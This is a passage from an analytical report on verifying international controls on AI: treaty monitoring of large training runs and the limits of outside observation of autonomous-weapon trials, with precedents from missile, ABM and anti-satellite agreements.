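Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will make agreement easier. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) tests the idea on an imagined treaty between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation, and an undeclared or unmonitored run above that limit would violate the treaty. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong.

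The treaty is meant to give each side warning of what the other is doing, without capping anyone's AI. Daley considers this a weaker but more plausible bargain than a cap. Even so, it depends on both sides expecting the competition to continue. A state that thought a short lead could give it a lasting advantage would have little reason to reveal its training runs.

Daley's objection to the optimists builds on the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. Better analysis makes it easier to catch violations but also to extract such secrets, and a rival could store the reports and study them later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less data, which leaves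 more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying.

To slow this cycle, Daley wants monitoring that separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what information has left the site. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a determined state.

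Baker is more hopeful because nuclear states overcame similar fears. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. But counting warheads reveals little about how they work, whereas AI inspectors need to check the training process, which is the developer's most valuable secret. Daley's concern therefore probably applies to sites that mix commercial and military work, unless attestation proves as private as its designers hope.

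### Why the signal is getting weaker

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a limit on training runs can work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit are not dangerous. Four developments threaten one or both of these conditions.

Training is becoming more efficient. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently improve threefold a year, so that a given result takes a third of the computation a year later. At that rate, the number of chips needed in the example would fall from 32,500 to 10,000, roughly the limit for satellite detection, in about 13 months. It would fall to 16, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered, in about seven years. If a treaty slowed the improvement to 50 per cent a year, as another estimate assumes, these periods would be about three and 19 years.

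Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. An earlier estimate quoted in *The Price of Progress* (2025) ranges from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. These figures exclude training costs, but they matter because a model can often solve harder problems if it has more computation during use. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities this way without another training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

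Armed forces can also adapt an existing model. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would prohibit further training of a finished model using more than 10^23 operations. On the assumptions used earlier, 100 H100s could reach that limit in 29 days, and they would fit in the 12-metre container. The starting model might be free, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

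Finally, developers can spread a run across many sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every batch of data, so they need to be close together. In distributed training, separate clusters work on their own copies of the model and exchange updates only occasionally. If the overhead were negligible, about 2,000 clusters of 16 chips could complete the 10^26 run in 90 days. A limit on each cluster's memory would make this harder, because every cluster must hold a full copy of the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, the largest runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

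### The case for watching large runs anyway

More efficient training also helps whoever has the most chips. If a small cluster can match last year's best model, a large one can probably produce something better, so a state that wants the most capable model will still have reason to build large clusters. The site in the example would cost about $1.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The first building at Horinger went into operation 20 months after land clearing began. Daley accepts large runs as suitable for monitoring for now, because they need chips, power and coordination and can produce evidence before the model is finished.

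This is a good argument for watching data centres. Other governments can use a new site to estimate roughly how much computing power a rival will have a year or more later, which matters if armies come to depend on large models for planning or cyber operations. But a new site reveals only capacity. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, enough for more than 370 runs like the one in the example at once. Large-scale computing goes on all the time, so a training run does not stand out like a nuclear explosion, which is rare and has no everyday civilian purpose.

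### Training runs against the five conditions

The table shows whether a leading general-purpose model and the software of a small attack drone meet each of the five conditions for a remotely verified control.

| Condition | Leading general-purpose model | Small attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer needs the large run | Yes for now, though adapting an existing model may be enough for military use | No |
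| Signal reaches outside sensors | The data centre is visible above about 10 megawatts, but the run is not | No |
| Observers can identify it | Not from a distance; a meter on site may reveal training, but not its purpose | Nothing to identify |
| Undetected runs bring little gain | Partly, and less each year | No, since small runs are all the developer needs |
| Detection comes in time | Construction gives early warning of capacity; warning of a run needs monitoring while it is under way | No |

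For the leading models, the main weakness is identification. States could reduce this weakness with meters, chip records and inspectors, but only if they agreed to these measures. A treaty on large training runs would therefore work more like nuclear reactor inspections than like a test ban. Daley adds that inspectors have to act during the run, because the owner can copy the model once it is complete.

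## What an outside observer can learn from a field trial

An autonomous weapon must eventually operate outdoors, where people other than its developers may see it. A control on autonomous weapons requires evidence both that a trial took place and that the machine chose its own target. Outsiders spotted some of the large drones tested in 2025 and 2026 without official help, but they learned about the drones' autonomy from developers and governments.

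### Satellites over a test base

China tests many of its most advanced military drones at a base near Malan, in the western region of Xinjiang. According to *Massive Chinese Stealth Flying Wing Emerges At Secretive Base* (2025), from the American defence news site TWZ, the first public sign of one very large drone there was a picture that the satellite company Planet Labs took on 14 May 2025 and later added to its archive. TWZ found a second type in an image from 14 August and described it in *Large Stealth Flying Wing Appears At Chinese Test Base*.

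By March 2026, TWZ could measure both flying wings, and its *China’s Massive Stealth Flying Wings Spotted Together At Secretive Test Base* (2026) gives their wingspans as about 173 and 137 feet (53 and 42 metres). Their official names and makers were still unknown. Journalists did all this with images that anyone can buy, so intelligence agencies probably knew more, and sooner.

The same pictures show the limits of satellite imagery. Both drones had apparently been flying for months before a satellite photographed them outdoors together. A satellite in low orbit photographs a base in seconds and moves on, so a crew that knows the satellite's schedule can keep an aircraft in the hangar until it has passed. The defence publisher Janes could make out the larger drone's wing shape and what looked like split control surfaces in low-resolution images, but could not assess its landing gear in detail.

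Small drones are even harder to see by satellite. The best commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so the larger Malan drone spans roughly 175 pixels, while an attack drone 40 centimetres across covers one or two.

### Closures, radio signals and budgets

States usually warn pilots and ships to keep out of an area where they plan to fire missiles. These notices are public and give the place and the hours, so an observer knows where and when to point a satellite. They rarely name the weapon. A country with large permanent ranges may not need a special notice, because civilian traffic already stays away.

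*YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an American drone fired an air-to-air missile in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. The target was digital, so an outside observer with binoculars would have seen a missile in flight but no target aircraft.

An observer may also learn about a trial from its radio signals. A test aircraft normally sends measurements to engineers on the ground, and most drones also have a control link. Receivers on ships, aircraft and satellites can pick up these transmissions and often locate their source, but encryption hides their content. A narrow beam or a low-power signal may never reach a foreign receiver.

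Budgets and official speeches can give years of warning. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the US Air Force wants at least 500 of its first uncrewed fighters by 2032. American budget documents describe such programmes in detail, but China publishes far less about its military spending. Unlike the seismic waves from a nuclear test, this kind of evidence therefore depends on how open the testing state chooses to be.

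### The American uncrewed fighters

The Air Force calls these jet drones collaborative combat aircraft, or CCAs. They are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots would direct them. General Atomics built one design, the YFQ-42A, and Anduril built a competing one, the YFQ-44A.

The YFQ-44A first flew on 31 October 2025 from an airport in Victorville, California. A bystander photographed it with two small training jets following it and sent the pictures to the news site TWZ, which published them in *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown (Updated)*. The Air Force confirmed the flight the same day. The flight was not much of a secret, since a general had called it "imminent" in September.

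The photographs showed what had flown, where and when, but observers learned only from Anduril's statement that nobody had been steering. The company called the flight semi-autonomous, meaning that the aircraft followed a mission plan and handled its own throttle and controls while an operator watched and could direct it with a button. The YFQ-42A had made its first flight two months earlier, controlled from a ground station, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. An observer at the airport fence would have seen a small jet without a cockpit in both cases.

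The YFQ-42A also changed modes in February 2026, when it flew its first semi-autonomous mission with software from another supplier, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). On 24 February, the YFQ-44A completed a series of test manoeuvres under one company's mission software, switched to another company's in mid-air, and flew the same test points again. An observer with a perfect view would have seen the aircraft repeat its manoeuvres but not the change of software. An Air Force colonel disclosed the switch at a conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*.

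*First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that by November several of these drones were flying in formation and practising long-range air combat under that first company's software. None of this is autonomous mode, which requires the weapon to choose its own targets. In the statement on the missile shot that Rogoway quotes, the Air Force said that earlier flights had checked the data link to the weapon and whether the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. That suggests a person ordered the shot, but outsiders have only the Air Force's statement as evidence.

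### Chinese carriers and swarms

On 30 October 2026 China announced that a stealth attack drone, the GJ-21, had taken off from and landed on the assault ship *Sichuan*. Xinhua's *China's first shipborne stealth reconnaissance-strike integrated drone completes first takeoff, landing* (2026) consists of one sentence, credits "a navy source" and dates the event only as "recently". Satam's *China Claims GJ-21 Naval UCAV has Flown from Type 076 Sichuan LHD* (2026) reports that China released no pictures of the event.

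Outsiders could already have guessed that a ship trial was coming. The ship has a catapult and arresting gear, and an unofficial photograph had shown the GJ-21 in flight with its tailhook, which catches a wire on deck, lowered. Together these are good evidence that the drone is designed to operate from a ship. They could not prove that it had landed on the ship, and they gave no information about who would choose its targets.

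The Jiutian, a 16-tonne drone designed to release swarms of smaller ones, was even less of a surprise. Its makers displayed it at an airshow in 2024, and a Chinese diplomat wrote in May 2025 that it would fly in June. It flew on 11 December, six months later than the diplomat had predicted, and the state aircraft company announced the flight the same day, according to TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025).

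Chinese officials stressed the Jiutian's civilian uses, such as disaster relief and surveying, and China Daily's *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (2025) says the aircraft can do both civilian and military work. This may well be true, but it also means that a test flight can be explained as civilian.

The public learns about swarm trials mainly through television. On 25 March 2026, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed a system called Atlas at a test range with three similar-looking targets. In the footage, an engineer says the swarm has "autonomously identified the command vehicle", and a drone then hits it. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) does not give the trial's date. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones and releases one every three seconds, so launching them all takes about two minutes and 20 seconds. A satellite would have to pass overhead during that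 time to see the launch.

### A Gripen with an invisible co-pilot

The Swedish trial was the hardest to notice, although it involved a full-sized fighter. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, an AI program called Centaur flew a Gripen E on three test flights with a human pilot on board. On the third flight, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft against a crewed Gripen D in mock long-range combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer, announced the flights on 11 June, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

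Saab said it had not needed an experimental aircraft and was not confined to military test ranges. A radar operator across the Baltic would have seen two Gripens practising, as they routinely do. According to Saab (2025), an airborne radar plane supplied extra target data, and the team sometimes switched off the command data to see how Centaur performed without it. An eavesdropper who noticed that the transmissions had stopped would have had little reason to connect this with AI, since crewed fighters also practise without outside help.

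The table sets out what was available to outsiders in each case.

| Trial | What outsiders could know without an announcement | What they learned from the developer or government |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-44A, first flight, October 2025 | The aircraft, the place and the day | That nobody was steering it |
| YFQ-42A, missile shot, November 2026 | Little, in secluded airspace | The missile, the digital target and the earlier checks on operator commands |
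| GJ-21 on the *Sichuan*, October 2026 | A drone with a hook and a ship with a catapult | That it had taken off and landed |
| Jiutian, first flight, December 2025 | The aircraft, once it was outdoors | Its planned uses, and the flight itself on the same day |
| Large drones at Malan, 2025–26 | Size, shape and base | Nothing, not even their names |
| Atlas swarm, footage of March 2026 | Possibly launches, if a satellite passed in time | The trial, and the claim that the swarm found its target |
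| Gripen E with Centaur, May–June 2025 | Ordinary fighter flights | That AI was manoeuvring the aircraft |

### Trials staged to impress

Most of the people who reported autonomy in these trials had a reason to exaggerate it. Anduril and General Atomics were competing for orders, and Saab sells the Gripen abroad. China's armed forces may want rivals to believe that Chinese swarms work, and the companies that build them want contracts.

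Television footage is weak evidence for the same reason. A state with a working swarm would broadcast a successful strike, but so would a state with an unreliable one, after filming ten attempts and choosing the best. The Atlas film also cannot show whether the software had been trained on the same vehicles parked in the same places. In another broadcast, engineers claimed that the drones complete their mission together "even with zero signal". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian firms report similar advances. Those reports make it more likely that China can build such a swarm, but they are hardly evidence of what the swarm did on the range.

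In September 2026, the developer's own research institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*).

Governments can complicate arms control by overstating or understating autonomy. A government might claim autonomy its systems do not have and so appear to break a rule it is keeping. Once a rule exists, though, the government has an incentive to understate autonomy and would describe the same trial as remotely piloted.

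### Clues to autonomous mode

Without a reliable statement, an observer has to infer the mode from how the weapon behaves. Nobody can steer a drone that has no control link, but the observer can only report that no receiver picked up a link, and there may have been one anyway. Many drones in Ukraine trail a hair-thin glass fibre, many kilometres long, through which the pilot sees video and sends commands. These drones emit no radio control signal, even though a human flies them all the way to the target.

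A drone may also need no orders because it is following a fixed route. Cruise missiles have flown to stored coordinates for decades. The person who entered the coordinates chose the target, so this is not autonomous mode, though the two can look identical from outside.

An observer can just as easily make the reverse error and conclude from a control link that a flight isn't testing autonomy. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an American F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight. Such an aircraft has a control link but still does most of its own flying. A weapon that chose its own targets might also keep a link so that a supervisor could call it off, and a shadow-mode flight has a link to its pilot.

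Jamming provides a better, though still inconclusive, test of autonomous targeting. An observer can sometimes see a drone continue its attack after a jammer is switched on, but a fibre-guided drone or a cruise missile would also continue, as would a drone with terminal guidance, which steers itself to a target that the pilot has marked. Stronger evidence would be a drone that lost its link, then found and attacked a target that had moved since launch. To recognise this, the observer would have to know when the link failed and what the pilot had seen up to then.

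Tight coordination within a swarm is good evidence of automation. In January 2026 Chinese state television said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, using AI and data links, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). If the soldier gave each drone five seconds of attention, getting through all 200 would take almost 17 minutes, so software must be doing nearly all the flying.

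An observer who sees drones flying in coordination cannot conclude that software picks the targets. A soldier could mark one ship and send the whole swarm after it. Drones do not even need to sense each other to fly in coordination. Entertainment companies put on light shows with more than 10,000 drones, each following its own stored path.

### The delay over a satellite link

Reaction speed is the clue closest to physical evidence. If a drone reacts to an unexpected event faster than any remote pilot could, no remote pilot controlled that reaction.

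Suppose that the pilot controls the drone through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator. The drone's video goes up to the satellite and down to the pilot, and the command goes up and down again. The signal covers the distance to the satellite four times, so the shortest possible reaction time is:

t = 4h / c + r

The signal has to travel four times the satellite's height of 35,786 kilometres. At the speed of light (299,792 kilometres a second), this takes 4 × 35,786 / 299,792, or 0.48 seconds. A pilot who is ready for a simple signal needs about 0.25 seconds more to press a button. In the total of 0.73 seconds, a jet flying at 250 metres a second covers about 180 metres. Real links are slower because equipment has to compress the video and pass it through ground stations.

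If a drone swerves 0.3 seconds after a missile leaves its launcher, a remote pilot cannot have made the decision over that link. Ordinary video at 25 frames a second is precise enough to measure the delay if it shows both the missile and the drone.

The result depends entirely on the link, as the table shows. The times are for a satellite directly overhead and exclude equipment delays.

| Link | Signal delay, both ways | With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds |
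|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | 0.48 seconds | 0.73 seconds |
| Satellite at 550 kilometres | 0.007 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Direct radio from 20 kilometres away | 0.0001 seconds | 0.25 seconds |

A human pilot could just about react in 0.3 seconds if the control link ran through a low satellite or the pilot were nearby. The pilot could be in another aircraft, as in the F-22 test, and two training jets followed the YFQ-44A on its first flight. An observer would have to rule out these kinds of human control before concluding from the reaction time that the aircraft acted on its own.

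A fast reaction is also better evidence of automated flying than of automated target selection. Autopilots correct for gusts many times a second, and software that dodges a missile may have no part in choosing what to attack. Choosing a target rarely has to happen in a fraction of a second, so a drone that circles for a minute before attacking could be waiting for a human decision or comparing pictures by itself.

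### How far one clue should move an observer

Clues like these are worth something, and Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue if autonomous) / P(clue if not autonomous)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the clue turns up in autonomous trials than in other ones.

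Suppose an analyst believes, from other evidence, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a small drone attacked in autonomous mode during a trial. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The analyst then learns that no receiver picked up a control link. Suppose also that receivers miss or find no link in 80 per cent of autonomous trials, with the rest keeping a detectable link for supervision, and in 40 per cent of other trials, where the drone uses a glass fibre, follows a stored route or is too far from the receivers. (These figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent.

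The clue has moved the analyst's estimate from "probably not" to "could be either". To reach 95 per cent from the same starting point, the analyst would need a likelihood ratio of about 44. Six independent clues as strong as this one would be enough, since 2^6 is 64.

Clues from a field trial are seldom independent. Suppose the analyst, having found no detectable link to the drone, also learns that it flew on through jamming. A fibre-optic cable or a stored route would explain both observations. Among trials with no detectable link, perhaps 95 per cent of autonomous drones and 90 per cent of non-autonomous drones would survive jamming. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.06, and the probability that the drone is autonomous rises from 46 to about 47.5 per cent. An analyst who treated the second clue as independent, with a ratio of 2, would wrongly have raised it to 63 per cent.

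If an uncrewed fighter keeps its data link on in every mode, detecting the link would have a likelihood ratio near 1, so the analyst should not change the estimate.

Real analysts do not have these percentages and would have to guess them. The conclusion holds even if those guesses are well off, because a likelihood ratio of 44 requires a clue that almost never appears in a piloted or pre-programmed trial. It is hard to name such a clue that an outsider could record, apart from a very fast reaction over a link known to be slow, and even that would show only whether a person or software was flying.

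### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous supposed attack by an autonomous weapon shows how little evidence such an attack may leave. In March 2020, forces of the Libyan government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, the United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about seven kilograms and carries an explosive charge, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon. It said such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

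The report describes what the weapons were programmed to be able to do, but does not explain how the panel knew which mode anyone had used. It does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anybody. It says the convoys were "remotely engaged", which fits a human pilot at least as well as an autonomous attack. Newspapers around the world nevertheless took the passage to mean that a robot had killed people on its own initiative for the first time.

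The manufacturer, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features. After the report appeared, STM's chief executive said that the Kargu-2 could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an interest in saying so, and nobody has published evidence that would prove or disprove his claim.

The panel was investigating illegal arms shipments, and the wreckage of a Kargu-2 in Libya would be good evidence of one because the weapon should not have been there. The wreckage would not show whether the drone had attacked autonomously, unless its memory held a log that survived the explosion. A government accused of breaking a ban on autonomous attacks could give the same answer as STM, and investigators would have the same difficulty checking it.

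### Ukraine as a testing ground

Developers no longer need their own test range if they can try a weapon in a war. Ukraine's government set up an agency called Brave1 in 2023 to bring together inventors, investors and army units. In July 2025 it opened Test in Ukraine, a scheme for foreign companies. A company sends its weapon, trains Ukrainian soldiers online, and receives reports on how the weapon performed at the front.

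When a company tests its software at a foreign front, an outside observer cannot find the trial by watching the company's home country. Satellite images of that country would show, at most, a crate leaving a factory. At the front, both armies launch thousands of drones a day, and an observer could not pick out the dozen that run new software.

Soldiers who come under attack can at least recover wreckage. When Ukrainian military intelligence took apart Russia's V2U attack drone in 2025, it found a small computer with an Nvidia processor designed for AI. This is better evidence than any satellite picture, since a drone that only relays video to a pilot has little use for such a chip. But the chip shows only what the drone could do, and a drone with terminal guidance might carry the same one. The evidence also comes from a weapon that is already in use.

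The war also produces data that reduce the need for trials. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage by the end of 2024, its founder told Reuters. Much of it shows real vehicles under real camouflage. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, the new defence minister, said that Ukraine would let its allies train AI models on its combat data. A developer in a country at peace could then train a drone to recognise Russian tanks without filming any itself.

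Peacetime developers can also avoid notice by flying a small drone in a sports hall, as the makers of the racing drone Swift did in a hangar, or by flying it outdoors as a civilian product. Following a cyclist for a sports video requires much the same software as following a truck, and an observer would have little reason to report a drone following a cyclist to an arms control agency. Developers can test the explosive charge separately, with a human pilot flying the drone.

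### Field trials against the five conditions

What an outside observer can learn depends more on the size of the system than on the country. Large uncrewed ships, like large aircraft, are easier to observe than small systems. They spend weeks at sea and in harbour, and the shape of some shows that nobody is on board. The American *Defiant*, a 55-metre vessel launched in 2025, has no accommodation for a crew. A photograph can therefore show that it is uncrewed, but not whether somebody ashore is controlling it.

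| Condition | Large aircraft and vessels | Small drones |
|---|---|---|
| Developer needs the trial | Yes for landing, handling and firing weapons; less so for the software, which can practise in a simulator or a crewed jet | Yes, but indoor, civilian-looking or combat flights may do |
| Signal reaches outside sensors | Often, though hangars and closed ranges hide single flights | Rarely, except from the battlefield |
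| Observers can identify it | The aircraft or ship, usually; autonomous mode, no | No |
| Undetected trials bring little gain | True of the machine, not of its software | No |
| Detection comes in time | Probably for a new type; not for a change of mode | No |

Small drones fail almost everywhere, so a ban on field trials would inconvenience only honest developers.

An outside observer can learn considerably more from trials of large systems, which in some ways resemble missiles more than software. A military would not send a fleet of uncrewed fighters to war without flying one first, and a drone cannot learn to land on a ship entirely in a simulator. Such programmes also take long enough for a rival to notice and respond. The YFQ-42A first flew 15 months before it fired its first missile, and the Air Force is still years from its target of 500 aircraft.

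A rival cannot tell a permitted aircraft from a forbidden one. TWZ quotes an executive of Helsing, Centaur's developer, as saying that Centaur gained the equivalent of about 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation. Work on the program had begun only six months before Centaur flew. The Gripen was already in production, and its flights with Centaur looked like any others. A state that wanted autonomous fighters could therefore build the aircraft openly as remotely directed ones, and develop the autonomous software on computers and in crewed aircraft.

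## Treaty rules for field trials

If states agreed on rules for field trials, the state running a trial could announce it, invite observers, or keep records for others to check later, so other states would not have to rely entirely on monitoring from a distance. Such steps are called confidence-building measures when they make a state's behaviour more predictable without limiting its weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as inviting foreign observers to military exercises and exchanging data on troop movements. A prohibition requires more, because each state has to convince the others that it is not doing what is banned. Agreements on missiles and satellites offer precedents for both confidence-building measures and prohibitions.

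### Launch notices and invited observers

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile. The notice states the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will come down. Each side can check the notices with early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of a large rocket. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. India and Pakistan have had a similar agreement since 2005, and China and Russia since 2009.

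A notice can still fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after informing Russia, but the message never got to the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The crews reported a possible missile attack, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

A similar rule for autonomous weapons might require several days' notice of any live-weapon trial of a large uncrewed aircraft or ship, giving the date, the area, the type of craft and the planned mode of operation. Satellites could often confirm everything except the mode. Any unannounced trial would be a breach, so observers would not have to answer the hardest question, which is whether a person or the machine chose the target. Rival intelligence services would learn from the notices how fast a programme was moving and when to watch. A state could evade the rule by declaring the wrong mode or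 calling a trial routine training. The rule could not sensibly cover small drones, because armies at war launch thousands of them every day.

European states went further with land exercises. Under the Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules, a state must invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. It must also show the other members any new type of major weapon within a year of first deploying it. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for the Zapad exercise in 2017, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Any threshold for drone trials would give states a similar incentive to underreport.

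Unlike satellites, observers at a drone trial could move the target vehicles after launch, or ask the operator to do nothing for ten minutes while the drone circled above them. If the drone attacked anyway, the observers would know that software had made the decision. If it held its fire, they would know only that it had not attacked with that day's settings, which the host could change after they left. The visitors to the Joint Verification Experiment could measure an explosion's yield, but no physical measurement shows whether a drone can attack by itself. Observers at a drone trial would also see how well the drone coped with decoys, information the host would want to hide.

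### Missile telemetry

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration to engineers on the ground. A rival that intercepts this telemetry can calculate how much weight the missile carries and how many warheads it releases, both of which arms control treaties limited.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to encrypt telemetry except where this would impede verification. The two countries never settled which measurements the exception covered. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet officials reportedly asked which data the Americans were missing, but American officials would not say, because the answer would have shown what the United States could intercept.

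START, signed in 1991, replaced this vague rule with a strict one. With limited exceptions, each side had to broadcast its telemetry unencrypted, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The exchange ran until the treaty expired in 2009. Under New START, which followed, each side shared telemetry from at most five launches a year, and the testing state chose which ones. Inspectors could visit bases to count the warheads on deployed missiles, so the two sides didn't need telemetry to check the treaty's limits and now exchanged it as a confidence-building measure.

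The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be a shared record of each live shot, with the sensor pictures, the targets the software proposed and the operator's commands. If genuine, the record would show who ordered the shot. But it could expose more than missile telemetry did, since the pictures and the software's choices together reveal what the software fails to recognise. It would also be easier to forge than telemetry, because foreign radar cannot record whether an operator pressed a button. Baker lists radar tracking of test flights among the checks on the missile treaties, and a false account of a missile's acceleration would not have matched the radar track.

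### The ban on testing "in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the systems that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range missiles. Both countries also had many air-defence missiles, which engineers might upgrade to do the same job. The treaty therefore prohibited giving other systems this ability or testing them "in an ABM mode". This ban is the closest precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons, because it dealt with permitted weapons that might acquire a forbidden ability.

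The ABM Treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation said in 1972 that the phrase would cover, for example, any test of an interceptor against a target that flew like a long-range ballistic missile. Radar could measure the target's flight path, so this definition tied an interceptor's hidden ability to a test that could be observed.

In 1973 and 1974, the United States observed a Soviet air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles during their test flights, and feared that the Soviet Union was upgrading it for missile defence. The Soviet Union replied that it had broken no rule, and the treaty did allow the use of radars for safety and measurement on test ranges. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's joint commission, and the tracking stopped shortly afterwards. The two sides agreed on a fuller definition in 1978.

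In the 1990s, new American defences against shorter-range missiles reopened the question. A 1997 agreement would have accepted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres a second, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The agreement never entered into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The rule stopped at least one suspicious practice, but its parties were still negotiating what it meant 25 years after signing the treaty.

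A corresponding rule would permit armed drones but ban live-weapon trials in autonomous mode. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) propose a broader ban on developing, testing, producing and using weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. Both are physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants such a ban. They argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous mode, and that large-scale testing would be hard to conceal.

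That was reasonable in 2013 but is much less so now. The Gripen flights with Centaur looked like ordinary fighter practice, and few of the other clues to autonomy would convince a sceptic. Radar can measure the target's speed, but a ban on testing in autonomous mode has no comparable quantity to measure. Developers could also split the forbidden test into two, one in which the software chooses targets with no live weapon on board and another in which a live weapon is fired under human control.

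Exceptions would also cause problems. Gubrud and Altmann would allow some automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells, under human supervision, where people are too slow to respond. This exception is sensible, but a state could use trials of a permitted defence to improve software for a forbidden attack, just as the Soviet radar might have been used for more than measurement.

### Anti-satellite tests

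In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from Earth to their target. According to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), this made official what had been implicit American policy since 2008. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* reports that about three dozen countries have made the same pledge and that the UN General Assembly backed the idea in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it. The pledge is not law in most of the countries that made it, including the United States, and a later government could drop it.

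Other states can hardly miss a violation of a ban on destructive anti-satellite tests. When Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in 2021, the US military counted more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris the same day, and the seven people on the International Space Station took shelter in their capsules. American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests have produced 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026). According to the Lowy Institute's article, a ban on such tests would be the easiest space rule to write into law because the event needs no definition.

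The pledge does much less to restrict the weapon itself, because a state can still build the missile and test almost the same technology in missile-defence trials. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026) explains that a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometres can typically lift the same payload to about 1,000 kilometres, high enough to reach many satellites. Satellites also follow predictable paths, so they can be easier to hit than missiles. The United States used a modified missile-defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008. At UN talks in July 2026, some states objected that a ban on testing alone would not cover development, deployment and use.

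Wreckage on a test range doesn't show whether an attack was autonomous or piloted. A trial outside permitted locations would come closest to an unmistakable violation. States could promise to fire live weapons from large uncrewed aircraft and ships only within declared ranges, much as the ABM Treaty confined tests of missile defences to agreed ranges. They could use satellites to look for launches and wreckage elsewhere. The rule would reveal little sensitive information, because rivals already know where most large ranges are, and it would keep risky trials away from borders and shipping. But a developer could evade it by simulating the weapon or trying it in another country's war.

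### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option. They proposed checking afterwards whether a human had ordered each attack:

1. The control console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. They might carry these codes on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
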